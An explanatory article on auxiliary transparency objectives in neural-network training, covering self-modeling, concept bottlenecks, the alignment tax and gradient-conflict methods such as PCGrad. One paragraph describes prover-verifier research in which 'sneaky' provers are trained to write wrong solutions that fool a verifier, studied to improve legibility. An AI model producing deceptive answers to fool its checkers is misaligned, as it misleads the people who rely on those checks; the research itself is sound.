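# When auxiliary objectives for transparency help or hurt a model's main task

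## What an auxiliary transparency objective is and what it can cost

A neural network learns a task by adjusting its parameters, the numbers that determine how it turns an input into an output, until its errors on a set of examples become small. Its main task is the one developers train and judge it on, such as recognizing handwritten digits or predicting the next word of a text. This procedure does not reward the network for being understandable, and the inside of a large network is usually very hard to follow. An auxiliary transparency objective is a second goal that developers add to the same training run to make the network's internals, reasoning or answers easier to inspect. It can improve performance on the main task, leave it unchanged, or make it worse.

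A small case contains all the parts. Premakumar, Vaiana and colleagues (2024), in *Unexpected Benefits of Self-Modeling in Neural Systems*, trained networks to read digits from MNIST, a collection of 28-by-28-pixel images of handwriting. Between the image and the answer sat a hidden layer of 64 to 512 units, each of which computes a number, its activation, for every image. The researchers widened the output so that the network had to name the digit and also predict the activations of its own hidden layer. They scored both outputs with a loss, a number that grows as the output gets worse, and minimized a weighted sum:

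L = L_main + λ · L_aux

Here L_main is the classification loss, which is large when the network gives the correct digit a low probability. L_aux is the squared difference between the predicted and actual activations, averaged over the units. The auxiliary weight λ sets how much L_aux counts, and λ = 0 gives the ordinary classifier. On the digit task, the team tried values of λ from 1 to 50.

Gradient descent trains the model on small batches of examples. For each batch, the computer calculates the gradient, which is how fast the loss would rise as each parameter increased, and moves every parameter slightly in the opposite direction. Because the loss is a sum, the gradient is too: g = g_main + λ · g_aux. Only the main term changes the output weights that classify the digit, and only the auxiliary term changes those that predict activations. Both terms change the hidden layer's parameters,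 because that layer feeds both outputs. The auxiliary objective can affect the main task only through these shared parameters.

Self-prediction is unusual because the hidden weights affect both the predictions and the activations being predicted, so training can lower L_aux either by predicting better or by making the activations easier to predict. It counts as a transparency objective because of the hope that the activations will become simpler.

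A network can memorize its training examples, so good performance on them is weak evidence that it will do well on new data. Researchers therefore measure loss or accuracy on held-out data, which the network was not trained on. Performance is in-distribution if the held-out data come from the same source as the training data, as with the 10,000 MNIST test images. It is out-of-distribution if the data differ systematically from the training data, such as street photographs of house numbers for a network that has only seen scanned handwriting. Many parameter settings may fit the training data equally well but behave differently on new data. Regularization is any pressure that favours some of these settings over others. A penalty on large weights is the standard example, but an auxiliary loss can also regularize as a side effect.

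Machine-learning researchers have long used auxiliary losses to improve a model's performance on its main task. *Generating Auxiliary Tasks with Reinforcement Learning* (2025) defines auxiliary learning in these terms, with the added tasks serving to regularize training. A transparency objective uses the same method, but its benefit is in what people can see or check after training, so a developer might reasonably keep it even if the main task doesn't improve.

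### What the objective acts on

Some transparency objectives, such as self-prediction, act on activations as a whole. *A Taxonomy of Training-Time Interpretability*, an essay on the design choices in this area, describes others. One penalizes the size of activations, which keeps most units near zero on any given input. Another trains a sparse autoencoder alongside the model. This helper network re-expresses activations as a combination of a few features from a large dictionary, and its reconstruction error is added to the model's loss.

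Other objectives act on single units. Oskin (2026), in *Training, Reading, and Editing Legible Transformers*, built language models in which many units can only take values v between 0 and 1, and added a penalty proportional to v(1 − v). The penalty is largest at ½ and zero at 0 and 1, so it pushes each unit towards a clear "absent" or "present". Objectives on named concepts also fix in advance what a unit should mean. In a concept bottleneck model, an intermediate layer has to match concepts that people have labelled, such as wing colour or beak shape in a photograph of a bird, and the model predicts its final answer from them.

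Training can also shape the explanation that a network gives with its prediction. Oskin's review of earlier work mentions self-explaining neural networks, which use an extra loss to keep explanations stable, so that nearly identical inputs receive similar explanations.

With language models, the target can be the written reasoning or answer itself. In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner, Chen and colleagues (2024) call reasoning "legible" when it is clear and easy to check. They trained small verifier models to judge whether a solution is correct, "helpful" provers to write correct solutions that the verifier accepts, and "sneaky" provers to write wrong solutions that fool it. This kind of training maximizes a reward, which is a loss with its sign reversed, so the same questions about competing terms and their weights apply.

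### Added losses, constraints and separate interpreters

An added loss penalizes a property but still allows it where it improves the main task enough to outweigh the penalty, whereas an architectural constraint rules it out. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained language models on Python code with only the ordinary prediction loss. After every training step they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero, and in their sparsest models only about one weight in a thousand remained. This leaves each unit with few enough connections for a person to trace.

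The taxonomy essay describes the trade-off between adding a loss and imposing a constraint. A developer can tune an added loss, apply it to selected layers or change it during training, but the main loss may outweigh it, or the network may satisfy it without becoming easier for anyone to understand. A constraint holds by construction but rules out solutions that might have been better. I would not rely too heavily on the claim that it holds by construction, though.

 

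*Understanding AI from the Inside* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026), a survey of the field, describes softmax linear units, which make the units of a layer compete so that a strong one suppresses the rest. The weaker units still carried many mixed features at low amplitude, and a later rescaling step in the network could amplify them again. Many designs combine an architectural constraint with an added loss. For example, Oskin's architecture confines units to the range from 0 to 1, and an added loss pushes them toward 0 or 1.

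Most interpretability research takes a finished model and trains a separate interpreter on it, such as a sparse autoencoder fitted to stored activations. This leaves the model's parameters unchanged, so it cannot affect main-task performance. But the interpreter only approximates the model's computation, which Barez and colleagues give as a reason for building interpretability in from the start. *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026) takes a similar approach to written answers. It keeps the model that solves the problem fixed and trains a translator to rewrite the solution in a form that is easier to verify. The solver loses no accuracy, though someone has to train and run the translator.

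### Help, no change and harm

Judging whether an auxiliary objective helped or hurt requires a baseline model trained without it, using the same data, the same compute and equal care in tuning. Performance on the main task may be better than the baseline's, indistinguishable from it, or worse. Researchers call the last case negative transfer.

A fair baseline sets the auxiliary weight λ to zero and matches the compute and tuning given to the model with the auxiliary loss. The auxiliary loss adds work to every step, so two runs with the same number of steps use different amounts of compute. A team that tries six values of λ and compares the best with a single baseline run may be measuring the benefit of six attempts. The baseline should also use its own best learning rate, which sets the size of each training step, because an auxiliary task can change the effective rate. In *An Analytical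 Theory of Auxiliary Learning*, Milanesio, Ingrosso and Osella (2026) analysed small networks with a shared hidden layer and two outputs, and found that an auxiliary task identical to the main one, added with weight λ, multiplies the effective learning rate by 1 + λ.

*Latent Class Concept Bottleneck Models* (2026) provides a well-documented example of "no change". It compares three kinds of concept model with and without an extra loss on an auxiliary output, using CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes.

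| Model | Accuracy without → with the loss (%) | Score under concept corrections, without → with (%) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Hard CBM | 68.90 → 69.03 | 81.89 → 82.89 |
| Amortized SCBM | 70.95 → 70.88 | 82.95 → 83.97 |
| LC-CBM | 71.42 → 71.46 | 82.68 → 84.47 |

The right-hand column summarizes accuracy as someone corrects more of the model's concepts, and it rises by one to two points. The changes in plain accuracy are all smaller than the variation between training runs that differ only in their random starting point, which was 0.1 to 0.4 points. A real drop in accuracy of a tenth of a point could go undetected, so "no change" always means no change larger than the experiment could detect.

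It also means only that there was no change on the data tested. Oskin reports language-model quality on par with a conventional model's, but one of the penalties discourages units from firing together, which may make it harder to combine familiar concepts in new ways. Oskin mentions this out-of-distribution risk without measuring it.

Even a perfectly matched baseline shows only that the extra objective had an effect, not that its transparency content caused it. A control objective of the same size and form, but without that content, can test whether the content mattered. *Revisiting Auxiliary Losses for Conditional Depth Routing* (2026), which studies networks that use more computation on some words than on others, includes such a control. The control keeps an auxiliary loss but shuffles the targets, so that each word receives another word's target.

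### The alignment tax

The drawbacks of such measures are usually called the alignment tax. Wiktionary's *alignment tax* traces the term to a 2019 talk by the computer scientist Paul Christiano, who credited the idea to the AI researcher and writer Eliezer Yudkowsky. An aligned system is one that does what people intend. LessWrong's *Alignment Tax*, a reference page on a forum where much of this discussion takes place, defines the tax as what such a system requires or gives up relative to an unaligned alternative, such as developer time, compute or performance. The tax can range from zero, where nobody has a reason to deploy the unaligned system, to a maximum where alignment makes the system useless. *Distinguishing three alignment taxes*, by the alignment researcher Jan Leike, separates taxes on performance, on development and on time to deployment. Transparency objectives can incur all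 three, and an objective with no negative transfer still carries a tax if it slows training.

One way to measure the tax on performance is the score a model loses at equal compute. *Safety Alignment as Continual Learning* (2026) defines it as the model's score on a general test before safety training minus its score afterwards. If an auxiliary objective is used from the first training step, there is no earlier score, so the model has to be compared with a separately trained baseline. When a model scores higher with the safety measure than without it, the result is called a negative alignment tax. Researchers disagree about whether transparency objectives generally have a negative tax.

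The other way is to measure the extra compute needed to reach an equal score. Leike proposes counting compute at the time of use. If the aligned model matches the unaligned one only when it produces two answers and submits the better one, it needs twice the compute, which is a tax of 100%. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (Canale, 2026) instead counts the training compute equivalent to the lost capability, and requires models to be compared at the same level of safety. A similar condition matters for transparency, because an objective with a tiny weight has almost no effect on capability but may also add almost no transparency.

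The same drop in performance can look very different under the two measures. Suppose that a model's loss falls with training compute C as C^(−0.05), an exponent chosen for illustration, and that a transparency objective raises the loss by 1% at every level of compute. Recovering that 1% takes 1.01^20 ≈ 1.22 times the compute, or 22% more. Gao and colleagues estimate that their weight-sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times the training and inference compute of ordinary models of comparable capability.

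Some published comparisons fit neither measure. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) reports that Steerling-8B, a language model trained under interpretability constraints throughout, comes within about 10% of the average benchmark score of similar-sized models that had 2 to 16 times its training compute. This is encouraging, but it doesn't show how large the tax is, because the models differ in compute, in score, and in other ways besides transparency.

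A single figure can also hide large differences between tasks. *The Alignment Tax Is Graded* (2026) trained one model of 4 billion parameters on preferences between pairs of answers. The model's performance stayed within five points of the original on an information-extraction task, fell slightly on a task of producing structured data, and fell severely on a routing task. The effect also depends on model size. In earlier work that Canale summarizes, models below about 10 billion parameters lost some capability from training on human feedback, while models of 13 and 52 billion improved on the same kind of test.

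### What decides the outcome

Whether an auxiliary objective helps or harms the main task depends largely on how well the two gradients agree, how much data there is, the model's capacity, the auxiliary weight, and whether the objective has a trivial solution. When the gradients point in similar directions in the shared parameters, a step that lowers one loss tends to lower the other, but when they oppose each other, progress on one undoes progress on the other. Scarce data leave many solutions open, so the auxiliary loss has more influence, good or bad, on which one training reaches. A large network can often satisfy both objectives when a small one cannot. In the digit experiments of Premakumar and colleagues, the main task broke down only in networks with 64 or 128 hidden units, at auxiliary weights of 20 and 50. The weight alone can also determine the outcome. In the linear network that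 Milanesio and colleagues analysed, a related auxiliary task lowers the error on new data at weights between 0 and 1, has no effect at exactly 1, and raises the error above 1. Oskin's penalty on v(1 − v) has a trivial solution because it is zero not only for a unit that detects something but also for a unit stuck at 1 whatever the input. When Oskin applied it without a safeguard, most of the penalized units in the feed-forward layers got stuck this way, and perplexity on the LAMBADA word-prediction test, where lower is better, was 240 instead of 153.

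## How a second loss interferes with the main task's gradients

Gradient interference, or gradient conflict, occurs when the auxiliary gradient opposes the main one in the shared parameters. A short calculation gives its effect on the main loss over one training step, and most methods for preventing the damage start from that calculation. But the direct tests so far suggest that single-step effects poorly predict the quality of the finished model.

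### The main loss after one joint step

From here on, g is the gradient of the main loss alone and a is the gradient of the auxiliary loss. A joint step moves the parameters from θ to θ − η(g + λa), where η is the learning rate. When the step is small, the change in a loss is close to the dot product of its gradient with the movement: multiply the two lists of numbers entry by entry and add up the results. For the main loss this gives

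ΔL_main ≈ g · [−η(g + λa)] = −η(|g|² + λ g·a)

*TME-ContextNet* (Ma, Wang and colleagues, 2026) gives the same expansion for a network that outlines and classifies cell nuclei in tissue images. The term −η|g|² is the progress the main gradient would make alone, and −ηλ g·a is what the auxiliary loss adds or takes away. The dot product g·a is positive when the gradients point in broadly similar directions, zero when they are at right angles and negative when they conflict. Only the shared parameters contribute to the dot product.

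If g·a is negative, the main loss still falls as long as λ is below |g|²/|g·a|, and rises above that threshold. The cosine similarity, cos φ = g·a / (|g||a|), measures the angle between the gradients and runs from −1 for opposite directions to 1 for the same direction. The threshold can also be written as |g| / (|a| |cos φ|). For two gradients of equal length, the threshold is 1 if they are exactly opposed, but 100 if the cosine is −0.01. So when the cosine is negative, whether the main loss falls also depends on the auxiliary weight and the relative lengths of the gradients.

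For example, a model with two parameters might have a main-task gradient g = (1, 0) and an auxiliary gradient a = (−1, 2). Then |g|² = 1 and g·a = −1, so the threshold for the auxiliary loss's weight is λ = 1.

- At λ = 0.5 the joint direction g + λa is (0.5, 1), and the main loss falls by 0.5η, half of what it would have fallen without the auxiliary loss.
- At λ = 1 the joint direction is (0, 2). The step changes only the second parameter, which has no first-order effect on the main loss, and main progress stops.
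- At λ = 2 the joint direction is (−1, 4), and the main loss rises by η.

The two gradients conflict only in the first parameter. Removing the component of a that opposes the main gradient leaves (0, 2). At λ = 2 the joint direction is then (1, 4), and the main loss falls by η, the same amount as with no auxiliary loss.

The calculation ignores curvature, the rate at which the gradient itself changes along the step. Ma and colleagues also give a bound that includes it. If the main gradient changes by at most K times the distance moved, then

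ΔL_main ≤ −η(|g|² + λ g·a) + (Kη²/2) |g + λa|²

The last term grows with the squared length of the joint step, whatever its direction. In the example, the bound guarantees progress on the main loss for learning rates up to 2/K without the auxiliary loss, but only up to 0.8/K with it at λ = 0.5. Even an auxiliary gradient at right angles to the main one lengthens the step, which narrows the range of learning rates guaranteed to reduce the main loss.

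### Switching the auxiliary loss off

*Adapting Auxiliary Losses Using Gradient Similarity* (Du, Czarnecki and colleagues, 2018) shows why a fixed weight can be a problem, using an example with a single parameter θ, a main loss (θ − 10)² and an auxiliary loss θ². If training starts at θ = −20, both gradients push θ upwards, so the auxiliary loss speeds up the main task. Once θ passes 0, the gradients are opposed and the auxiliary loss hurts the main task. If the auxiliary loss has a constant weight λ, training settles at θ = 10/(1 + λ). For λ = 1, that is θ = 5, where the main loss is 25 instead of 0.

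Their remedy is to check the cosine at every step:

1. Compute the main and auxiliary gradients separately on the shared parameters.
2. Update the parameters that belong to only one of the outputs with that output's own gradient.
3. If the cosine between the shared gradients is zero or positive, update the shared parameters with the sum of the two.
4. If it is negative, update them with the main gradient alone.

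A softer version multiplies the auxiliary gradient by the cosine when the cosine is positive and by zero otherwise. Under either rule, the auxiliary part never has a negative dot product with g, so every sufficiently small step lowers the main loss until its gradient vanishes. This proves that training converges on the main task but doesn't guarantee how fast. The team constructed a case in which the rule makes training slower than using no auxiliary loss.

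In experiments, the cosine rule partly protected the main task. In one, the main task was to classify upright handwritten digits and the auxiliary task was to classify rotated ones. With a rotation of 45 degrees, the error on upright digits was 2.15% without the auxiliary task, 2.36% with a plain sum of the losses and 2.10% with the cosine rule. At 135 degrees the figures were 2.11%, 2.50% and 2.37%, so the rule removed only about a third of the added error. Results varied by 0.1 to 0.2 percentage points between runs, which makes the smaller differences hard to interpret.

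The rule depends on the sign of a quantity that is often close to zero, so noise in the gradients estimated from a batch of examples can flip it. When the main task was to recognize one class of photographs and the auxiliary task was to recognize an unrelated class, the rule took about 15,000 steps to start blocking the auxiliary loss. In a navigation task where the auxiliary loss trained the model to copy a perfect teacher, the rule did worse than adding the losses, because noise made it discard helpful gradients.

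Du and colleagues assume that only main-task performance matters, so ignoring the auxiliary loss does no harm by their standard. But a developer using a transparency objective also wants readable activations, and the model gets no training towards readability whenever the rule ignores that loss. It may even become less readable. In the two-parameter example, a step along g alone raises the auxiliary loss by η.

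### Gradient surgery

Yu, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Gradient Surgery for Multi-Task Learning*, proposed removing only the part of a gradient that conflicts. Their method, PCGrad (short for "projecting conflicting gradients"), leaves gradients unchanged when their cosine is zero or positive. When the cosine is negative, it replaces each gradient by its projection onto the plane at right angles to the other. For the auxiliary gradient the formula is

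a′ = a − (a·g / |g|²) g

and for the main gradient it is the same with g and a exchanged. With more than two tasks, PCGrad repeats this for every pair in random order, and then adds up the results.

PCGrad treats the tasks symmetrically, so it also alters the main gradient g. Several later projects use a one-sided version that projects only the auxiliary gradient and leaves g unchanged. The table shows the results of applying the remedies to the example with g = (1, 0) and a = (−1, 2).

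| Update rule | Joint direction | Change in main loss | Change in auxiliary loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Plain sum, λ = 2 | (−1, 4) | +η | −9η |
| Auxiliary loss switched off | (1, 0) | −η | +η |
| PCGrad, λ = 2 | (0.8, 4.4) | −0.8η | −8η |
| One-sided projection, λ = 2 | (1, 4) | −η | −7η |
| Plain sum, λ = 0.5 | (0.5, 1) | −0.5η | −1.5η |

In this example, one-sided projection looks like the best option for a transparency objective, since it protects the main task and keeps most of the progress on the auxiliary loss. It keeps that much only because most of a was already at right angles to g. If a were (−1, 0), projection would remove all of it, and the objective would have no effect on the shared parameters. The projected step is also still long, so at λ = 2 the curvature bound guarantees progress on the main loss only for learning rates below about 0.12/K.

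Yu and colleagues expected conflicting gradients to do damage when one is much longer than the other and the curvature is high. Conflict alone is not enough, because a small gradient step on the summed loss lowers that loss even when the gradients conflict. When one gradient is much longer, it dominates the step. High curvature then makes the dominant task improve less than its gradient predicts and the other task worsen more. For two tasks, they proved that one PCGrad step gives a lower total loss than an ordinary step if the conflict, the difference in length, the curvature, and the learning rate are all large enough.

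The reported gains from PCGrad were also large. On a benchmark of ten simulated robot-arm tasks, PCGrad learned all ten, while ordinary joint training learned fewer than half. On a 20-task version of an image classification benchmark, it raised the accuracy of a strong existing method from 74.7% to 77.5%. The theory behind the method is weaker. *Conflict-Averse Gradient Descent for Multi-task Learning* (2021) points out that PCGrad has no clear quantity that it minimizes at each step, and that its convergence proof covers only two tasks with convex (bowl-shaped) losses, unlike the losses of neural networks. Even in that case, PCGrad may stop early, at a point where the two gradients are exactly opposed and the projections cancel both.

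### Tuning the weight instead

An option that takes less compute is to keep the plain sum and choose a good λ. *In Defense of the Unitary Scalarization for Deep Multi-Task Learning* (Kurin, De Palma and colleagues, 2022) compared an even simpler baseline, with every weight fixed at 1, with PCGrad and several other specialized optimizers on three image benchmarks and on simulated robot-arm tasks. All methods used standard regularization such as weight penalties and early stopping, and no specialized optimizer consistently beat the plain sum.

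The robot-arm tasks came from the benchmark where Yu and colleagues had reported their largest gain. Kurin and colleagues stored more past experience for training, added a weight penalty and changed how the rewards were scaled. With those standard measures, simply summing the losses worked as well as PCGrad on the ten tasks. Summing also needed much less compute, because specialized optimizers usually need a separate gradient for each task. On a benchmark with 40 facial attributes, PCGrad took about 35 times as long as the plain sum per pass through the data. The overhead would be far smaller with one main and one auxiliary loss, but it would still be part of the alignment tax.

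*Do Current Multi-Task Optimization Methods in Deep Learning Even Help?* (Xin, Ghorbani and colleagues, 2022) similarly found, in large experiments on language and vision tasks, that specialized optimizers did no better than traditional optimization. Kurin and colleagues cite this work as evidence that tuning the weights of a plain sum of the losses is enough.

Some algebra makes these results less surprising. Write λ* for the threshold |g|²/|g·a|. When the gradients conflict, the projected auxiliary gradient is a′ = a + g/λ*, so the one-sided joint direction is

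g + λa′ = (1 + λ/λ*) g + λa

The projected step is the same as that of a plain sum with the smaller weight λ/(1 + λ/λ*), which is always below λ*, and the learning rate multiplied by 1 + λ/λ*. In the example, projection at λ = 2 gives the same step as a plain sum at λ = 2/3 with three times the learning rate. Projection therefore automatically sets a new weight and learning rate for the shared parameters at each step. Kurin and colleagues prove a related result for PCGrad, which they describe as rescaling the task losses by changing amounts. A fixed λ can't adapt from step to step, but adapting seems to have helped little in these experiments.

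Kurin and colleagues suggest that the specialized optimizers help by regularizing. When they removed the explicit regularization on the facial-attribute benchmark, these optimizers delayed overfitting much as a weight penalty does. They also tested GradDrop, a method that randomly masks gradient entries whose signs differ between tasks. A version that masked entries regardless of sign performed almost the same. If GradDrop's benefit came from avoiding conflict, this version should have done worse.

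They acknowledge that their results allow for exceptions. These benchmarks also count every task towards the score, whereas a transparency objective may need a different weight to protect one main task. Ma and colleagues tried eleven auxiliary weights from 0 to 1 and found that performance did not rise or fall steadily with the weight, but they trained only one model at each weight, so some of the variation may be due to chance. Tuning the weight also can't help if the auxiliary task hurts the main task at every nonzero weight.

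### Whether conflict predicts harm

All of these remedies except tuning treat a negative cosine between the gradients as a sign that the auxiliary loss is harming the main task. Jiang, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this directly in *ForkMerge*. They used DomainNet, a collection of images in several styles. The main task was recognizing either paintings or quick sketches, and the remaining styles served as auxiliary tasks. Starting each time from the same partly trained network, they took one joint training step, measured the cosine, and compared the network's performance on held-out images with that of a network trained on the main task alone.

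The cosine between the gradients did not correlate strongly with how much the main task gained or lost. In some cases the damage was worse when the gradients agreed closely. Replacing the auxiliary tasks with a penalty on large weights produced a similar pattern. That penalty often opposes the main gradient, since fitting the training data tends to require larger weights, yet it is a standard way to improve performance on new data.

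They also distinguished weak from strong negative transfer. In the weak kind, the auxiliary task harms the main task at the chosen weight λ, but a developer could avoid the harm by tuning λ to some other positive value. In the strong kind, every positive weight does harm. In their experiments, the painting task showed weak negative transfer and the sketch task showed strong negative transfer.

ForkMerge ignores the angle between the gradients. It trains two copies of the model for a number of steps, one on the main loss alone and the other on both losses. It then averages the copies' parameters in the proportion that performs best on held-out data for the main task, and repeats the process from the merged model. If joint training has only done harm, the jointly trained copy gets a weight of zero. The ForkMerge paper reports better results than earlier methods on several benchmarks. For a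 transparency objective, the method has the same drawback as the cosine rule, because it chooses the proportion without considering transparency.

In *Does Gradient Conflict Predict the Understanding—Generation Trade-Off?*, Jiang, Luo and colleagues (2026) followed whole training runs, a broader test than one step from one network. They trained small language models, with all 3.2 million parameters shared between two tasks: turning a text description into a 5-by-5 grid of coloured cells, and answering questions about such a grid. They tested seven ways of merging the gradients, including a plain sum and a PCGrad-style method, each with three mixtures of data and three random starting points, for a total of 63 configurations. Each configuration's final score was its average accuracy on the two tasks.

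If conflict during training predicts harm, configurations with more early conflict should end with lower scores. The team tested this with rank correlations, which compare two orderings and run from −1 to 1, between conflict about a quarter of the way through training and the final score. They looked for a correlation of at least 0.3 in size with a confidence interval that excluded zero, and no measure of directional conflict met this standard. The correlation was −0.15 for the average cosine and 0.02 for the share of parameter groups in conflict. The strongest was −0.20, for the average size of the conflict, with an interval from −0.46 to 0.08. Final training loss, by contrast, had a correlation of −0.93 with the score.

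Some correlations were larger when measured at the end of training, but their signs were the opposite of what the theory predicts. Scores were higher where the average cosine was lower (correlation −0.32) and where more parameter groups were in conflict (0.34). Differences between the merging methods probably explain some of this. One method ended with by far the most closely aligned gradients but scored only 0.69, against 0.81 for the plain sum. Another failed completely at generating grids and scored 0.27, although its conflict measurements were similar to the plain sum's.

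The team also tested the effect of conflict by removing varying fractions, from none to all, of the generation gradient's component along the question-answering gradient. Complete removal changed the final score by −0.002, while scores from different random starting points varied by about 0.037. This is weaker evidence than it sounds, because there was little conflict to remove. Before the intervention, conflict averaged 0.005 on a scale where 1 means exactly opposed gradients. The one-step formula predicts that removing so little conflict would hardly matter.

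The result has other limits. With 63 configurations, the experiment could reliably detect only correlations of about 0.36 or more, so a modest link between early conflict and final performance remains possible. Neither task was a transparency objective, and the two had equal priority, whereas a transparency objective is secondary to the model's main task. The models were also tiny by current standards. Still, the experiment weakens the case for treating conflict as evidence of harm without checking the outcome.

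### Conflict in robotics and video models

Gradient conflict plays a more important role in two larger studies from 2026. Sun, Zhuang and colleagues (2026), in *Artificial Foveated Perception for Mitigating Shortcut Learning in Robotic Foundation Models*, trained robot-control models to imitate demonstrations while an auxiliary loss aligned the models' visual attention with the robot and the relevant objects. The purpose was to make the robots more reliable, but the auxiliary loss is close to a transparency objective because a person can compare an attention map with the relevant objects. The team used one-sided projection to protect the action-prediction loss.

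The gradients conflicted, and projection took effect, on 11,152 of 20,000 training steps (56%). Without projection, the total loss fell at first, then spiked and did not recover. With projection, it fell smoothly. This supports using projection to stabilize training. But the total loss includes the auxiliary loss, so the spike alone doesn't show that action prediction got worse, and the comparison includes only loss curves, not the success rates of the resulting robots.

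Sun and colleagues report success rates only for ordinary training and for training with both the auxiliary loss and projection. With both, one model's success rate on a simulated kitchen task rose from 82% to 89% in familiar scenes, and from 22% to 59% when the researchers added distracting objects. An auxiliary objective can therefore oppose the main gradient on more than half of all steps and still improve the main task, at least when projection removes the opposing component.

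Wu and Hong (2026), in *AcrossVAM2.0*, adapted a text-to-video model with 5 billion parameters. They used an auxiliary loss to train it to predict how points on visible surfaces move and when they disappear from view. In the last 100 updates of three runs, the gradients of the main and auxiliary losses conflicted 41%, 58% and 53% of the time, although their average cosine in each run was within 0.004 of zero. Wu and Hong conclude that gradients can conflict frequently even when their average cosine is near zero, and that training should address the conflict at every step.

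The figures also have a less worrying explanation, which is that the two gradients could be unrelated. In a space with millions of dimensions, two unrelated directions are almost always nearly perpendicular, and their small dot product is about as likely to be negative as positive. Unrelated gradients would therefore conflict on about half of all steps, with an average cosine near zero. First-order effects add up across steps, so the small gains and losses would also tend to cancel over the run. The 56% in the robotics study is only a little above this chance level, so a count of conflicting steps is of little use without the sizes of the dot products.

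Wu and Hong compared training with and without projection, using three random starting points for each. Both versions improved the consistency of tracked points in all three runs, and the average improvement was slightly larger without projection. Sharpness improved in all three runs with projection and in two of three without it. Projection may help sharpness, but three runs are too few to establish that. Although projection removed the first-order harm from every step, the finished model was worse on one measure of video quality than a model trained without the auxiliary loss. Its Fréchet video distance, which compares the statistics of generated and real videos, was 0.202 rather than 0.182 (lower is better).

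### Why a whole run can differ from one step

The one-step formula describes a small movement from one set of parameters. That step changes the gradients and so every later step, which means the formula covers only the point at which a run with an auxiliary loss separates from a run without one. Du and colleagues discuss how a step that raises the main loss might still help later. It could push the model out of a poor solution that ordinary training would have settled into, or move it off a long, flat stretch, where progress is slow, to the edge of a steep valley. They did not see this happen in their experiments, and they suspect it is less likely in very large networks, which have fewer poor solutions to get trapped in.

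The formula also concerns the training loss, while developers care about performance on new data. A step that makes the model fit the training examples more slowly may keep it from memorizing them, as the experiment with the weight penalty suggests. The angle between the two gradients is therefore not enough to determine whether an auxiliary loss reduces error on new data, or at what weight.

Projecting the auxiliary gradient doesn't guarantee a harmless update if the optimizer rescales the gradients afterward. Most large models train with Adam or a variant, which rescales each parameter's update according to the recent size of its gradients. Suppose the main gradient is g = (1, 1), the projected auxiliary gradient is (−1, 1), and the optimizer multiplies the first parameter's update by 4 and the second's by 1. The two gradients are at right angles before rescaling. After rescaling, the main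 gradient contributes −5η to the change in the main loss, and the auxiliary gradient contributes +3η for each unit of λ. At λ = 2, the main loss rises by η.

Conflict between the gradients during training is also a poor predictor of lasting harm to the main task. If training on the plain sum converges, it stops where g + λa = 0, with both gradients averaged over the whole training set. At that point, either both gradients are zero or they are exactly opposed. If both are zero, no small change to the parameters would improve the main loss, however often the gradients conflicted along the way. If they are opposed, the auxiliary loss is keeping the model from a better solution to the main task, as in the example that settled at θ = 5 instead of 10. This second outcome is less likely in a network with spare capacity, which may be why the main task broke down only in the smaller digit networks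 of Premakumar and colleagues.

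## How a second loss lowers or raises error on new data

A model's error on new data depends on which solution training reaches and how much that solution depends on chance in the training examples. An auxiliary loss can lower the error by averaging out some of the chance variation. It can also raise the error by pulling the model away from the best solution to the main task.

### When both tasks share the same ideal solution

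The averaging effect is easiest to see when the main and auxiliary tasks share an ideal solution. Milanesio and colleagues built such a case from two small networks of the same design, a teacher and a student. The teacher's weights are fixed, and its outputs serve as the correct answers. Each network has one hidden layer and two outputs, one for the main task and one for the auxiliary task, each with its own weights on the hidden units. The task correlation ρ measures how similar those two sets of output weights are. It is 1 if they are identical and 0 if they are at right angles. The student starts with the teacher's output weights and has to learn only the hidden layer. Adding the auxiliary loss doesn't change the ideal solution, because a student that copied the teacher's hidden layer exactly would be perfect at both tasks.

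The student never quite gets there, because random noise in the training labels keeps knocking its weights off target. It sees a fresh example at every step, so it can't memorize anything, but with a constant learning rate its weights end up jittering around the ideal. The error on new data then settles at a level proportional to the learning rate times the variance of the label noise. For a linear network, where the hidden units just pass on weighted sums of their inputs, and a small learning rate, the error relative to training without the auxiliary task is

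relative error = 1 − ρ² λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ)

The fraction λ(1 − λ)/(1 + λ) peaks at λ = √2 − 1 ≈ 0.41, so the best weight is the same for every correlation. That weight lowers the error by 17% when ρ = 1 but only 4% when ρ = 0.5, because the reduction is proportional to the square of the correlation. Too large a weight can raise the error by much more than the best weight lowers it. At λ = 2 and ρ = 1, the error is 67% higher than without the auxiliary task.

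The case ρ = 1, where both outputs are the same, shows why. Each example then comes with two independently noisy copies of one label. Averaging the copies multiplies the noise variance by (1 + λ²)/(1 + λ)², but the second loss also multiplies the effective learning rate by 1 + λ, which increases the jitter. The relative error is the product of these two factors.

| λ | Noise variance (ρ = 1) | Effective learning rate (ρ = 1) | Relative error, ρ = 1 | Relative error, ρ = 0.5 |
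| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 0.41 | 0.59 | 1.41 | 0.83 | 0.96 |
| 1 | 0.50 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0.56 | 3 | 1.67 | 1.17 |

Noise is lowest at λ = 1, but the doubled learning rate cancels the benefit exactly.

The results change if the weights on the two losses must add up to 1, with 1 − w on the main loss and w on the auxiliary one. For identical tasks, the effective learning rate then stays constant, and the relative error is 1 − 2w + 2w², which falls to one half at w = 0.5 purely through averaging. For unrelated tasks (ρ = 0), the relative error is 1 − w, so a useless auxiliary task also seems to halve the error at w = 0.5. It does so only by halving the learning rate on the main task, which a developer could do without the auxiliary task.

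The best weight also depends on how noisy the auxiliary labels are. If the standard deviation of their noise is δ times that of the noise in the main labels, the best weight is √(1 + 1/δ²) − 1. For identical tasks, when the auxiliary labels have half the noise, the best weight is 1.24 and reduces the error by 38%. When they have twice the noise, the best weight is 0.12 and reduces the error by less than 6%. This could matter for transparency objectives, because people make mistakes when they label concepts, while a computer can calculate a target such as an activation exactly.

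Milanesio and colleagues found similar behavior in nonlinear networks, which they tested with a smooth S-shaped activation function and with ReLU, which replaces negative values with zero. In these networks, the gain depended on the particular output weights and not just on their correlation. An auxiliary weight of 1 still left the error unchanged, and the best auxiliary weight in the simulations was below 0.5. When they calculated the best auxiliary weight for randomly chosen output weights, it was always below 0.41 for the S-shaped function but sometimes higher for ReLU.

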